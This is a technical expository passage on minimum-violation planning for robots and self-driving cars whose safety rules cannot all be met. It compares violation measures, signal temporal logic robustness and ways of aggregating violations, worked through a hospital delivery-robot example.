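# Minimum-Violation Planning When Safety Specifications Cannot All Be Satisfied

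## Conflicting constraints and the minimum-violation idea

Minimum-violation planning is used when a robot or other automated system has no plan available that obeys all of its rules. The planner picks the plan that breaks them least. The idea comes from robotics and control engineering, where many of the worked examples involve self-driving cars. Unlike ordinary planning, it needs a numerical measure of how badly a plan breaks a rule and a way to weigh a breach of one rule against a breach of another. The problem is harder when the rules are guessed from people's behaviour or feedback, because the planner may break a real rule to obey one that doesn't exist.

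### Plans, objectives and rules

A planner is a program that takes a model of how the world responds to actions and returns a plan, which is either a trajectory or a policy. A trajectory is a fixed sequence of states and actions, such as driving to the lift, waiting, and turning left. A policy assigns an action to every state the system might end up in, which matters when outcomes are partly random. The objective is a number the planner is designed to minimize or maximize, such as travel time or energy use. A rule is a condition that a plan has to meet. Engineers also call a rule a constraint, or a specification when they write it in a formal language.

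Ordinary constrained planning then looks like this, with $J$ as the objective (lower is better) and $v_i$ as the violation of rule $i$:

$$\min_{p} J(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(p) = 0 \ \text{ for every rule } i$$

The function $v_i$ measures violation. It is zero when plan $p$ meets the rule and larger the worse the breach. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, defines a rule as a function of this kind. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error, uses a closely related problem. In the standard form, which appears in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative cost stays below a limit $d$.

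A hard rule eliminates every plan that breaks it, while a soft rule only penalizes those plans. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, explain that a planner can enforce a minimum following distance directly as an inequality, whereas a rule that drivers may break under certain conditions can enter the cost function as a penalty. A robotic museum guide in Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, has both kinds of rule. It must show visitors two exhibitions in a set order (hard), and it should stay out of the staff office, the library and, when it is busy, a certain passage (soft). The key to the second exhibition is in the office, so the robot has to break the office rule to complete the tour. The strategy that the solver found enters the office but avoids the library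 throughout.

Designers decide which rules are hard and which are soft, and their choices differ. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, put constraints such as the robot's physical limits in a strict class and rules that may need to give way in a negotiable class. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, have no strict class. In their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot, even the norm against injuring humans has a finite weight, 40,000 times that of the norm to keep the floors clean. A strict class can still leave the planner without an acceptable plan, because relaxing the soft rules does not help when two hard rules conflict.

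### What goes wrong when no plan complies

A set of rules is jointly infeasible when no available plan satisfies all of them. If the rules are hard constraints, no admissible plans remain for the objective to rank, so the solver reports that the problem has no solution. It rejects a plan that breaks one rule by a centimetre just as it rejects a plan that grossly breaks them all. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) describe earlier work on automatic controller synthesis as finding a compliant strategy if one exists and reporting failure otherwise.

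A car in traffic still needs something to do when its planner reports failure, so engineers add a fallback, which is usually to stop. Wu and Lyu describe a car that must yield to an approaching ambulance, never cross the double yellow centreline, and keep a minimum clearance from obstacles and other vehicles. In a narrow or partly blocked lane, no manoeuvre may satisfy all three rules, so the car stops and obstructs the ambulance. Wu and Lyu cite reports of robotaxis blocking an ambulance in San Francisco and of a similar event in Austin. Stopping is itself a plan that breaks the rule about yielding to ambulances, but the fallback does not account for that violation.

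Reinforcement learners often replace the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[ J(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right) \right]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ (higher is better), $J_C(\pi)$ is its cumulative cost, and $\lambda$ is a weight on cost above the limit $d$, which the algorithm tends to raise for as long as the policy violates the constraint. In theory, this does not solve the infeasible case. If every policy costs more than $d$, raising $\lambda$ lowers the bracketed expression without bound, so every policy has a value of minus infinity. In an actual training run, $\lambda$ would keep climbing until the return hardly mattered and the learner was in effect just reducing the overrun, which would produce a minimum-violation policy of a sort, though not by design.

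Another approach is to maximise the probability of meeting all the rules instead of requiring certainty. This is natural when outcomes are random, and it works well as long as some plan has a decent chance of success. Kasenberg and Scheutz give an example where it fails. Their robot has a norm that all rooms should always be clean, but a human wanders between two rooms and makes a new mess with probability 0.2 at each time step, and the robot must occasionally dock to recharge. Sooner or later a room will be dirty, so the probability of keeping the norm for ever is zero under every policy. Vacuuming whenever possible and never leaving the dock are therefore equally good by this measure.

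The tie is the extreme case of a more general weakness in the criterion, which gives no credit for partial compliance. Suppose one plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting every rule and otherwise ends in disaster, while another is certain to break a single rule slightly. A planner that maximises the probability of meeting every rule will choose the first plan, because the second has no chance of meeting them all.

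Norm conflicts cause a different problem for purely logical reasoners. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a norm conflict exists when $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both obligatory but cannot both hold. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that, under very basic principles of this logic, a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory, which doesn't help the reasoner choose an action either.

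### The minimum-violation idea

Minimum-violation planning takes into account the size of the violation, which all of these methods discard. Tůmová and colleagues describe the aim as fulfilling the most important rules while violating, perhaps only temporarily, some of the less important ones. In their example, a car leaves its lane to pass a parked car, because staying in lane matters less than not hitting anyone. In the same year, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) applied the idea to a real vehicle, an autonomous golf cart, which overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to the correct lane.

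When the rules can all be satisfied together, a planner that minimises violation before optimising anything else will return a compliant plan, because such a plan has zero violation and no plan can have less. In practice, minimum-violation planning is often a fallback. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a vehicle in which a nominal planner first looks for a fully compliant trajectory and a second program may try to repair a failed attempt. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if neither succeeds.

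Writing exceptions into the rules can prevent some conflicts. If a car may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle, the rule can include that exception, and then no conflict arises. Manas and colleagues describe a framework that layers exceptions on top of a base rule, which lets the system distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones and log the reason. But whoever writes the rules has to foresee each conflict. Ten rules have 1,013 subsets of two or more members, any of which could clash in some situation, and Halder and colleagues call enumerating such cases cumbersome and often intractable. Exceptions seem worth writing for the conflicts that come up every day, but the system still needs a way to handle the others.

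### Where infeasibility comes from

Sometimes the rules contradict one another, as with "always avoid room A" and "eventually visit room A". More often the rules are logically consistent, but the system cannot physically satisfy them all. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (2014) gives an example with two requirements on the order in which two objects reach a location. The requirements are consistent, though they look contradictory, because the logic allows both objects to be there together. But the model does not let the two objects move at the same time, so no trajectory satisfies both requirements. A restaurant robot in the monograph by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues has the same problem. It should answer each request from either of two tables at the next instant, but it cannot be at both tables at once.

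The environment or another agent can also make every compliant plan impossible. Singapore's driving handbooks advise a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a solid double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that these rules conflict when a car is badly parked, unless the lane can fit two cars side by side with a metre between them, which takes 4.6 metres for cars 1.8 metres wide. They also work through a left turn across oncoming traffic. The oncoming car can reach the crossing point in two steps, and if it stays there, the turning car can never complete its turn without a collision. The designer therefore has to assume that the oncoming car will eventually clear the junction. If it breaks down there instead, the guarantee no longer holds. Other people's rule-breaking has a similar effect. Wongpiromsarn mentions a highway with a 65 mph limit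 on which most people drive at 80, where keeping to the limit and keeping up with the traffic may each raise the risk of an accident.

Rules can be too strict. Much law is vague, but a planner needs numbers. German law requires a "sufficient distance" to the car ahead, and Manas and colleagues report in their survey that one team made this precise using court interpretations and rules of thumb, such as half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. A planner that treats 50 metres as a hard minimum has no compliant plan once another car merges 30 metres ahead, although a human driver would just ease off for a few seconds. Another team in the survey allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match how the police enforce them.

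Finally, a learning system may infer a rule incorrectly. If nobody in the demonstrations used a certain door, the learner may conclude that the door is off limits. If that door is on the only lawful route, this mistaken rule conflicts with a real one. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) raises the possibility that learning the constraints makes infeasibility more likely.

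The solver finds no solution in any of these cases, but the right response differs. The planner may need to wait at a blocked junction, or slightly exceed a threshold that is too strict. Breaking an imaginary rule is harmless if the planner knows which rule is imaginary, but usually it can't be sure.

A standard way to represent that uncertainty is a posterior over rules, which lists possible rule sets with the probability that each is the true one, given the demonstrations or feedback the learner has seen. The learner computes these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each rule set's prior probability by how likely the observed behaviour would be if that rule set were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a porter can choose between two equally convenient corridors and takes the right-hand one three times out of three. This behaviour is certain if a rule forbids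 the left-hand corridor, and has a probability of 1/8 if there is no rule and the porter picks at random. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of the rule is 1/(1 + 1/8), or about 0.89, which leaves an 11% chance that the rule does not exist.

### A running example

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has to bring a package to a ward by a fixed time while following three rules. Rule 1 is to keep a set distance from people, rule 2 is to stay out of a marked area of the floor, and rule 3 is a speed limit. The corridor is crowded and the robot is late, so only three plans would get the package there in time. Plan A is to wait for the people to pass and then drive much too fast. Plan B is to squeeze past them, cut across a corner of the marked area and speed a little. Plan C is to go round them through the marked area, slightly over the speed limit.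 The table gives invented values for each plan's violations, on a common scale from 0 (rule met) to 10.

| Plan | Rule 1: distance from people | Rule 2: marked area | Rule 3: speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An ordinary constrained planner rejects all three plans. A planner that maximises the probability of full compliance scores each of them zero. Comparing the plans rule by rule does not settle the choice either, because in any pair, each plan does better than the other on at least one rule.

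To rank them, a minimum-violation planner first needs a way to measure violations. The 7 for speeding could stand for the top speed or the time spent above the limit, and using a common scale assumes that a 3 for brushing past a patient is as bad as a 3 for driving too fast. The planner also needs a way to combine the three numbers in a row, such as adding them up, looking only at the largest, or comparing the most important rule first.

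The remaining choice is how to handle uncertainty about the rules. The marking on the floor may be left over from building work, in which case rule 2 does not exist and plan C's true violations are (0, 0, 2). The planner could average over the possibilities or prepare for the worst one. Wongpiromsarn offers similar options (expected, worst-case or tail risk) for uncertainty about how other road users will behave, but in that work the rules are known. A robot that is unsure whether rule 2 exists could predict everyone's movements perfectly and still not know whether plan C violates it.

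## Measuring how far a plan violates a rule

Plan A's score of 7 for speeding in the hospital example was invented. In practice, a designer has to choose the function that produces such scores. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) advises choosing it by considering situations in which the rule is broken, because that is when the function's values start to affect what the car does.

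### Four measures of one violation

Their example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. Let $e(t)$ be the car's excess speed at time $t$, which is zero whenever the car is at or below the limit. There are four simple ways to turn $e(t)$ into a single number:

- The yes-or-no count is 1 if the excess is ever above zero, and 0 otherwise.
- The duration is the total time for which the excess is above zero.
- The peak magnitude is the largest value that $e(t)$ reaches.
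- The accumulated magnitude is the integral of $e(t)$ over time. For a speed limit, this is the extra distance that the car covers by speeding.

Now compare a plan that speeds briefly but by a lot with one that speeds slightly for a long time.

| Measure | 65 km/h for 6 seconds | 50 km/h for 60 seconds | Smaller violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no count | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Duration | 6 s | 60 s | brief plan |
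| Peak magnitude | 20 km/h | 5 km/h | long plan |
| Accumulated magnitude | 33 m | 83 m | brief plan |

Each measure also ignores some differences between violations. Under the yes-or-no count, a car that has reached 46 km/h gains nothing by slowing down, because it has already broken the rule. Under duration, going much faster may count as a smaller violation if it ends the episode sooner. Under the peak, a car that has reached 65 km/h can stay at that speed indefinitely without increasing its violation. The accumulated magnitude accounts for both size and time, but it treats 20 km/h over the limit for 6 seconds as equal to 2 km/h over for a minute, which most people would not.

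Censi and colleagues go from the yes-or-no count to the duration, and then to the duration multiplied by the peak excess. For the two plans above, this product equals the accumulated magnitude because the excess is constant. The product is much larger than the accumulated magnitude for a car that drives at 46 km/h for a minute but touches 65 km/h for one second of it. The peak excess of 20 km/h times 60 seconds gives 1,200, while the accumulated magnitude is 79 in the same units (km/h times seconds).

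Squaring the excess changes the ranking again. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) scores speeding by squaring the excess, averaging it over the whole trajectory and taking the square root. Over a two-minute drive, that gives about 4.5 km/h for the brief plan and 3.5 km/h for the long one, so the long plan now has the smaller violation, although its accumulated magnitude is two and a half times as large. For distance from pedestrians, the same paper uses the peak violation, which seems right to me only if one very close pass is worse than several slightly close ones.

 

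*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that formalises 19 driving rules, shows that the choice of measure can change which trajectory is preferred. Its default score for clearance from other vehicles is the largest shortfall along the trajectory, which favours plans that never come extremely close to another vehicle. An alternative score adds up all the shortfalls, which penalises plans that stay slightly too close throughout.

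The choice of what to measure also matters. To score leaving the drivable area, Chang and colleagues started with the area of the car that is out of bounds. That number stops growing once the whole car is outside, so a car one metre beyond the kerb would score the same as one in the middle of a field. They therefore added the squared distance from the drivable area, so that the score keeps rising as the car moves farther away. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still lowers the violation score when a collision is unavoidable.

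Severity also need not increase linearly with the size of the deviation. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) describes a robot that is 40 cm off its preferred path. The robot is close to a collision if the margin is only 50 cm, but people routinely deviate that much in a wide corridor.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The four measures suit a rule about one quantity, such as speed. Many rules combine several conditions and deadlines, and engineers often write them in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to real-valued signals such as speed and position, and includes a numerical score for how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. In the older linear temporal logic (LTL), formulas are only true or false, so planning with LTL requires a separate measure of violation, such as the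 number of time steps that must be deleted from a plan to make it comply.

The basic unit of an STL formula is a predicate, $p(y,k) \ge 0$, where $y$ is the trajectory and $k$ is a time step. "At least one metre from people" becomes "distance minus 1 is at least 0". Larger formulas follow this pattern:

$$\varphi ::= (p \ge 0) \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2 \mid \mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi \mid \mathbf{F}_I\,\varphi$$

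The symbols $\neg$, $\wedge$ and $\vee$ mean "not", "and" and "or". $\mathbf{G}_I$ means "always during the interval $I$", and $\mathbf{F}_I$ means "at some time during $I$", usually read as "eventually". The full language also has operators for "until" and "since".

Robustness is a signed number, positive when the formula holds with some margin and negative when the trajectory violates it. The standard version, space robustness, builds up from the predicates:

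$$
\begin{aligned}
\eta^{\,p \ge 0}(y,k) &= p(y,k) \\
\eta^{\neg\varphi}(y,k) &= -\eta^{\varphi}(y,k) \\
\eta^{\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2}(y,k) &= \min\left(\eta^{\varphi_1}(y,k),\ \eta^{\varphi_2}(y,k)\right) \\
\eta^{\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2}(y,k) &= \max\left(\eta^{\varphi_1}(y,k),\ \eta^{\varphi_2}(y,k)\right) \\
\eta^{\mathbf{G}_I\varphi}(y,k) &= \min_{k' \in k+I} \eta^{\varphi}(y,k') \\
\eta^{\mathbf{F}_I\varphi}(y,k) &= \max_{k' \in k+I} \eta^{\varphi}(y,k')
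\end{aligned}
$$

"And" and "always" take the minimum because a single failure violates them, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because a single success satisfies them.

Suppose the hospital robot must always stay a metre from people and must eventually come within half a metre of the ward door. At four time steps, its distance from the nearest person is 2.0, 1.4, 0.7 and 1.6 metres. Subtracting 1 gives 1.0, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6, so the "always" part has robustness −0.3. Its distance from the door is 12, 8, 3 and 0.2 metres. Subtracting each from 0.5 gives −11.5, −7.5, −2.5 and 0.3, so the "eventually" part has robustness 0.3. The whole formula's robustness is the smaller value, −0.3, which means the robot came 30 cm too close to someone.

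To get a violation measure from this, Halder and colleagues keep only the negative part:

$$c_{\varphi}(y) = -\min\left(0,\ \eta^{\varphi}(y,0)\right)$$

The robot's penalty is 0.3. The penalty is zero whenever robustness is zero or more, so passing people at five metres instead of one does not reduce it. For a rule of the form "always $p \ge 0$", this penalty equals the peak magnitude.

### Soundness and reverse soundness

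A robustness measure is sound if a value of zero or more guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula, so every violation receives a positive penalty. It is reverse sound if a negative value guarantees a violation, so only violations are penalized. A measure with both properties gives zero penalty exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula.

A plain average over time is not sound. If a car is one metre over the lane boundary for one step and one metre inside it for the next nine, its average margin is +0.8 metres. The positive average hides the violation, so a minimum-violation planner would not penalise it.

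The opposite error is common because the minimum has sharp corners, which cause trouble for solvers that follow gradients. One smooth replacement in the comparison by Halder and colleagues is

$$-\frac{1}{\nu}\log \sum_i e^{-\nu \kappa_i}$$

where the $\kappa_i$ are the values to combine and $\nu$ sets how closely the result follows the true minimum. It never exceeds the true minimum, so it is sound. But take two conditions that the car meets by 5 cm each, with $\nu = 10$. The formula gives about −0.02, which means that the car pays for a violation it hasn't committed. Two centimetres is harmless by itself, but in a close contest the planner could break some other rule to avoid this charge.

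### Two overtakings with the same robustness

Halder and colleagues object to space robustness for a different reason. Consider a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. One trajectory returns to the lane after passing, while another goes equally far over the line but stays out. The lane rule's space robustness depends on the largest departure, so it is the same for both trajectories and gives no basis for choosing the one that returns.

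The problem is worse when the car replans halfway through the manoeuvre, at its furthest point from the lane. The minimum over the new plan then includes the car's current position, which no steering can change. Every plan that takes the car no further out therefore gets the same score, whether the car returns to the lane immediately or never returns.

STL also has time robustness measures, which count how long a predicate keeps its sign. The left-time version counts forward from the current step. These measures can distinguish a short excursion from a long one, but not a tyre on the line from a car fully in the oncoming lane.

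Halder and colleagues therefore combine the two in what they call space-left-time robustness. It replaces the value of each predicate with

$$\varrho(y,k) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(p(y,k)\right)\ \max_{\tau}\left( w\,\frac{\tau}{K} + \left|p(y,k+\tau)\right| \right)$$

where $K$ is the number of steps in the planning horizon, $w$ is a positive weight, and $\tau$ runs over the numbers of steps for which $p$ keeps its current sign without a break. The absolute value keeps the measure sound. Without it, a deep but short violation could come out positive. The rest of the recursion still uses the ordinary minimum and maximum.

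For an "always" rule, the lowest value comes from the first step of an excursion, because the count of steps is longest from there. Each step of the excursion then gives a sum, its departure plus $w$ times the fraction of the horizon elapsed since the excursion began, and the cost is the largest of these sums.

Suppose the horizon is 20 steps and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the car moves immediately to its full departure and immediately back. A car that is one metre out for five steps has a largest $\tau$ of 4 and a cost of $1 + 0.2w$. A car that is one metre out for 13 steps has a cost of $1 + 0.6w$. With $w = 2$, the costs are 1.4 and 2.2, so the planner chooses the shorter excursion.

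The weight matters more when one plan strays farther from the lane than another but returns sooner. A third car swings 1.5 metres out for only two steps, giving a violation score of $1.5 + 0.05w$. This is worse than the five-step plan's score when $w = 2$ (1.6 against 1.4) and better when $w = 5$ (1.75 against 2). The two tie at a weight of about 3.3. Raising $w$ favours getting back to the lane quickly over staying close to it.

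The measure counts only the worst unbroken excursion, so a car that weaves out of its lane five times is penalized no more than a car that does so once. The accumulated magnitude would include all five excursions.

### The case against averaging

Averaging is the more obvious way to account for time. *Robust Motion Planning employing Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2017) introduced an early measure of this kind, Discrete Average Space Robustness, and later researchers proposed many variants. Some reproduce the simple measures from the speeding example. If "always" returns minus the fraction of steps that violate the predicate, the cost is the duration of the violation divided by the horizon. If it returns the average of the predicate's values with positive ones set to zero, the cost is the accumulated magnitude divided by the horizon. Setting positive values to zero also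 removes the unsoundness of the plain average, because compliance at one time can no longer cancel a violation at another.

Halder and colleagues accept that averaging over time works for a simple "always" rule, but they object that the same operator also averages over the parts of an "and". In their example, a trajectory scores −100 on one part, violating it, and +0.1 on the other, satisfying it. The power mean with an exponent of 1 counts the satisfied part as zero and returns −50. They argue that this badly understates the violation and obscures which part caused it.

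Suppose a formula has two parts, and a trajectory violates one at −100 and satisfies the other, which counts as 0. Averaging gives −50. If the planner only compares trajectories on that formula, halving every score doesn't change their order. But averaging can mislead when the −50 is compared with a score from outside the formula. A second rule with a single part violated at −60 would look worse than the first, although its violation is smaller. If the first formula had ten parts, nine of them satisfied, the −100 would shrink to −10. Averaging also gives −50 to a trajectory that violates both parts at −50, which may or may not be equally bad.

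### Comparing metres with seconds

A planner that weighs rules against one another needs their violations on comparable scales. A yes-or-no count is comparable across rules because it has no units, but it ignores severity. Duration is also comparable, since it is measured in seconds whether the rule concerns speed or distance, but a second of violating one rule may be more serious than a second of violating another.

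The peak magnitude of a violation depends on the units used to measure it. Grover and colleagues give the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 mm from a wall and keep the temperature at 18 degrees or more. If the temperature is 10 degrees too low, its robustness is −10, and if the robot is 20 mm too close to the wall, the robustness is −20. The formula takes the minimum, −20, so the temperature violation has no effect on the result. If the designer measures the distance in metres instead, the distance violation becomes −0.02 and the minimum becomes −10, from the temperature, even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. The accumulated magnitude has the same problem because it multiplies those units by time.

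Changing units does not affect how either of these measures ranks plans on a single rule. It can change the ranking under space-left-time robustness, which adds a time term to a distance within one rule. The weight $w$ converts between time and distance, so a designer who switches from metres to centimetres has to multiply it by 100. Halder and colleagues consider $w$ easy to tune because one only has to look at the range of the predicate. But in their traffic scenarios they use $w = 15$ for every predicate, while noting that the predicates' ranges vary greatly. They set the scale of each rule's cost by hand and leave automatic normalisation to future work.

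Xiao and colleagues normalise every score to lie between 0 and 1. They divide excess speed by the highest speed the vehicle can reach, and a shortfall in distance from a pedestrian by the largest clearance the rule could require. This removes the units, but the scores still depend on the choice of divisor. A car doing 20 km/h over the limit has a normalised peak excess of 0.2 if its top speed is 100 km/h, but 0.1 if its top speed is 200 km/h.

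*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) removes the units differently. It uses model predictive robustness, which evaluates a predicate by the fraction of the vehicle's possible future states, among those considered, that comply with it. Distances and speeds both become fractions. The score reflects how easily the car can comply, not how much harm a violation would do.

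### Writing one rule as two

Suppose the designer of the hospital robot replaces rule 2, on the marked area, with two rules, one for the robot's wheels and one for its body, and each gets the score rule 2 had. Before the change, the violations add up to 7 for plan A, 9 for plan B and 6 for plan C, so C is best. Afterwards they add up to 7, 12 and 10, so A is best. The change makes the robot wait and then drive much too fast, even though the rules still forbid the same things.

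If the planner adds up the results, this kind of split increases the total under every measure, because both new rules record the same violation. Total duration and accumulated magnitude stay the same if the split instead divides the time between the rules. For example, if the designer writes separate speed limits for the first and second halves of a road, the minute at 50 km/h becomes two 30-second violations, which still add up to 60 seconds. The summed peak doubles from 5 to 10 km/h, and the yes-or-no count rises from 1 to 2.

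Neither kind of split changes space robustness as long as the parts stay in one formula joined by "and", because repeating a number does not change the minimum. However, space robustness ignores every violation except the worst. Space-left-time robustness is nearly as stable, but a split can change how long a violation lasts. Suppose a car is too close to the vehicle ahead for three seconds, then immediately too close to the one beside it for another three. A single predicate for the smallest clearance margin gives one six-second violation, while separate predicates give two three-second violations, of which only the worse counts.

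Averages depend on how the designer writes the formula. Halder and colleagues express the lane rule both as "inside the left boundary and inside the right boundary" and as a single predicate equal to the smaller of the two margins. A car one metre over the left line has a space robustness of −1 in both versions. If "and" instead averages the negative parts of the two margins, the first version gives −0.5 and the second still gives −1.

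Dividing by the number of parts protects against exact duplicates, since the average of two equal scores is the original score. Xiao and colleagues average the scores for clearance from moving vehicles over the left, right and front. They also divide by the number of pedestrians before taking the square root. A close pass that scores 0.5 with one pedestrian on the street therefore scores about 0.16 if nine others are standing at a safe distance, even though the person the car nearly hit is no safer.

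Weighted counts have a related problem, since the score depends on how the designer divides the rules. Chang and colleagues describe an error value that gives each broken rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules with lower priority. In their four-rule example, a collision weighs 8 and a breach of right-hand clearance weighs 1, for a total of 9. If the designer splits right-hand clearance into two rules of the same rank and the car breaks both, the collision's weight rises to 16 and the total to 18. The collision still outweighs everything below it, but scores from the two rule lists are not comparable.

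Censi and colleagues also split a rule deliberately, dividing "no collisions" into collisions for which the car would be at fault and collisions that others cause, and giving the first kind higher priority. To merge two rules of equal rank, they allow any function that strictly increases with each violation, such as a weighted sum with positive weights. Taking the larger violation does not qualify, because violations of 3 and 1 would get the same value as violations of 3 and 2.

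## Minimising total violation or the largest violation

Once every rule has a violation score, the planner still has to turn each plan's scores into a ranking. If no rule takes priority over another, it can count the broken rules, add up the violations, or look only at the largest one:

$$
N(p) = \#\{\,i : v_i(p) > 0\,\} \qquad T(p) = \sum_i w_i\,v_i(p) \qquad M(p) = \max_i\, w_i\,v_i(p)
$$

The positive weight $w_i$ expresses how much one unit of violation of rule $i$ matters. With every weight set to 1, the hospital example comes out like this:

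| Plan | Violations | Rules broken | Total violation | Maximum violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 7) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| B | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | (0, 4, 2) | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Plan A breaks the fewest rules, plan C has the lowest total violation, and plan B has the smallest maximum violation. The designer's choice of formula alone therefore determines whether the robot waits and then drives much too fast, goes round through the marked area, or squeezes past people.

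All three formulas belong to one family, which raises each violation to a power $r$ and adds up the results. With $r = 1$, the sum is the total violation. As $r$ shrinks towards zero, every positive violation contributes about 1, which gives the count. As $r$ grows, the largest violation dominates the sum. In the example, plan A has the lowest sum for $r$ below about 0.8, plan C from there to about 3.5, and plan B above that. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021), a tutorial, describes the case of an infinite exponent, called the weighted Chebyshev method, which minimises the weighted maximum.

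These objectives are older than robot planning. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed goal programming in the 1950s for business problems in which a firm could not meet all its targets. The method gives each goal a target and minimises either the weighted sum of the shortfalls or each shortfall in strict order of importance. A version that minimises the largest shortfall followed in the 1970s. A safety rule can be treated as a goal with a target of zero violation.

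### What each objective assumes

Counting broken rules requires no common scale, but it assumes that breaking one rule is as bad as breaking any other, or at least that each rule has a fixed weight however badly it is broken. That is reasonable if a breach has the same consequence whatever its size, as when every broken rule means one incident report. Otherwise, ignoring severity is a serious fault. Plan A would still rank first if its speeding score were 700. Once the robot has broken the speed limit, driving faster doesn't raise the count, so the planner has an incentive to solve its other problems that way.

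Adding violations makes sense if a unit of one violation is as bad as a fixed number of units of another, however badly the plan breaks either rule. The total then measures overall damage, and it's hard to argue against minimising that. Moving from plan B to plan C cuts the first violation by 3 and the third by 1 but adds 1 to the second, so the total falls by 3 and the gains outweigh the loss.

The fixed exchange rate between violations is doubtful. Going from 0 to 1 adds as much to the total as going from 9 to 10, and enough trivial breaches will outweigh a grave one. Suppose one plan breaks eleven rules by 1 each and another breaks a single rule by 10. The second plan has the lower total, even if a 10 means knocking a patient over. Giving that rule more weight only changes how many trivial breaches it takes to outweigh the collision. A strict ranking of the rules would prevent such trade-offs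 between them altogether.

The maximum also requires a common scale, but the designer only has to say which of two violations is worse, not by how much. If we square every score in the example, the maxima become 49, 9 and 16, and plan B still wins. The total requires the designer to say how much worse one violation is than another, for example that it is twice as bad, because rescaling the scores can change which plan wins. If we take the square root of every original score, the totals become about 2.6, 5.2 and 3.4, and plan A replaces plan C as the winner.

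If a planner minimises the largest violation, no improvement on the other rules can compensate for making the worst violation worse. The case for this is strongest when the rules protect different people, because a patient whom the robot brushes against gains nothing from the robot staying within floor markings more often.

When plans are ranked by their largest violation, their smaller violations have no effect. A fourth plan with violations (0, 0, 3) would tie with plan B, although it is better on two rules and no worse on the third. A plan is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other plan does at least as well on every rule and better on at least one. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* notes that, in general, the weighted Chebyshev method may return solutions that are not Pareto-optimal. Minimising a total with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal plan, because a plan that was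 better on one rule and no worse on the others would have a lower total.

An unavoidable violation causes more trouble for a planner that minimises the largest violation. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth rule, on noise, and all three plans violate it by 8. Every maximum is now 8, so the planner has no reason to prefer a plan that keeps clear of people to one that brushes against them. The totals all rise by 8, so their order stays the same.

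None of the three objectives measures the extra harm that can come from breaking two rules at once. Plan B passes close to people while speeding, which is probably more dangerous than the two separate scores indicate. Each formula uses one score per rule, so a designer who is worried about the combination has to write a rule for it.

### Breaking ties and normalising scores

The usual fix when plans tie on the largest violation is to compare the next largest. The planner sorts each plan's violations from largest to smallest and compares the sorted lists entry by entry, so it prefers (3, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 3). With the unavoidable 8 included, the lists are (8, 7, 0, 0) for plan A, (8, 3, 3, 3) for plan B and (8, 4, 2, 0) for plan C, so the planner again chooses plan B.

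This only helps when the tie is exact. A plan with violations (0, 0, 3.01) still loses to plan B, which is a strange result for a difference of 0.01. Adding a small multiple of the total deals with near-ties:

$$M(p) + \rho\,T(p)$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, plan B scores 3.9 and the plan with the single violation of 3.01 scores about 3.3. But this again allows, to a limited extent, smaller violations of some specifications to offset a larger violation of another. Of the original plans, C replaces B as the preferred plan once $\rho$ exceeds one third, so the designer has to decide how much offsetting to allow.

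Both the total and the maximum depend on the scales and weights of the rules. Halder and colleagues complain that weights vary greatly from one scenario to another, are easy to misinterpret and often require normalisation, all of which makes them laborious to tune. One common way to normalise is to divide each violation by the worst value for that rule among the available plans. In the hospital example the divisors are 3, 4 and 7:

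| Plan | Normalised violations | Total | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0.75, 0.43) | 2.18 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1, 0.29) | 1.29 | 1 |

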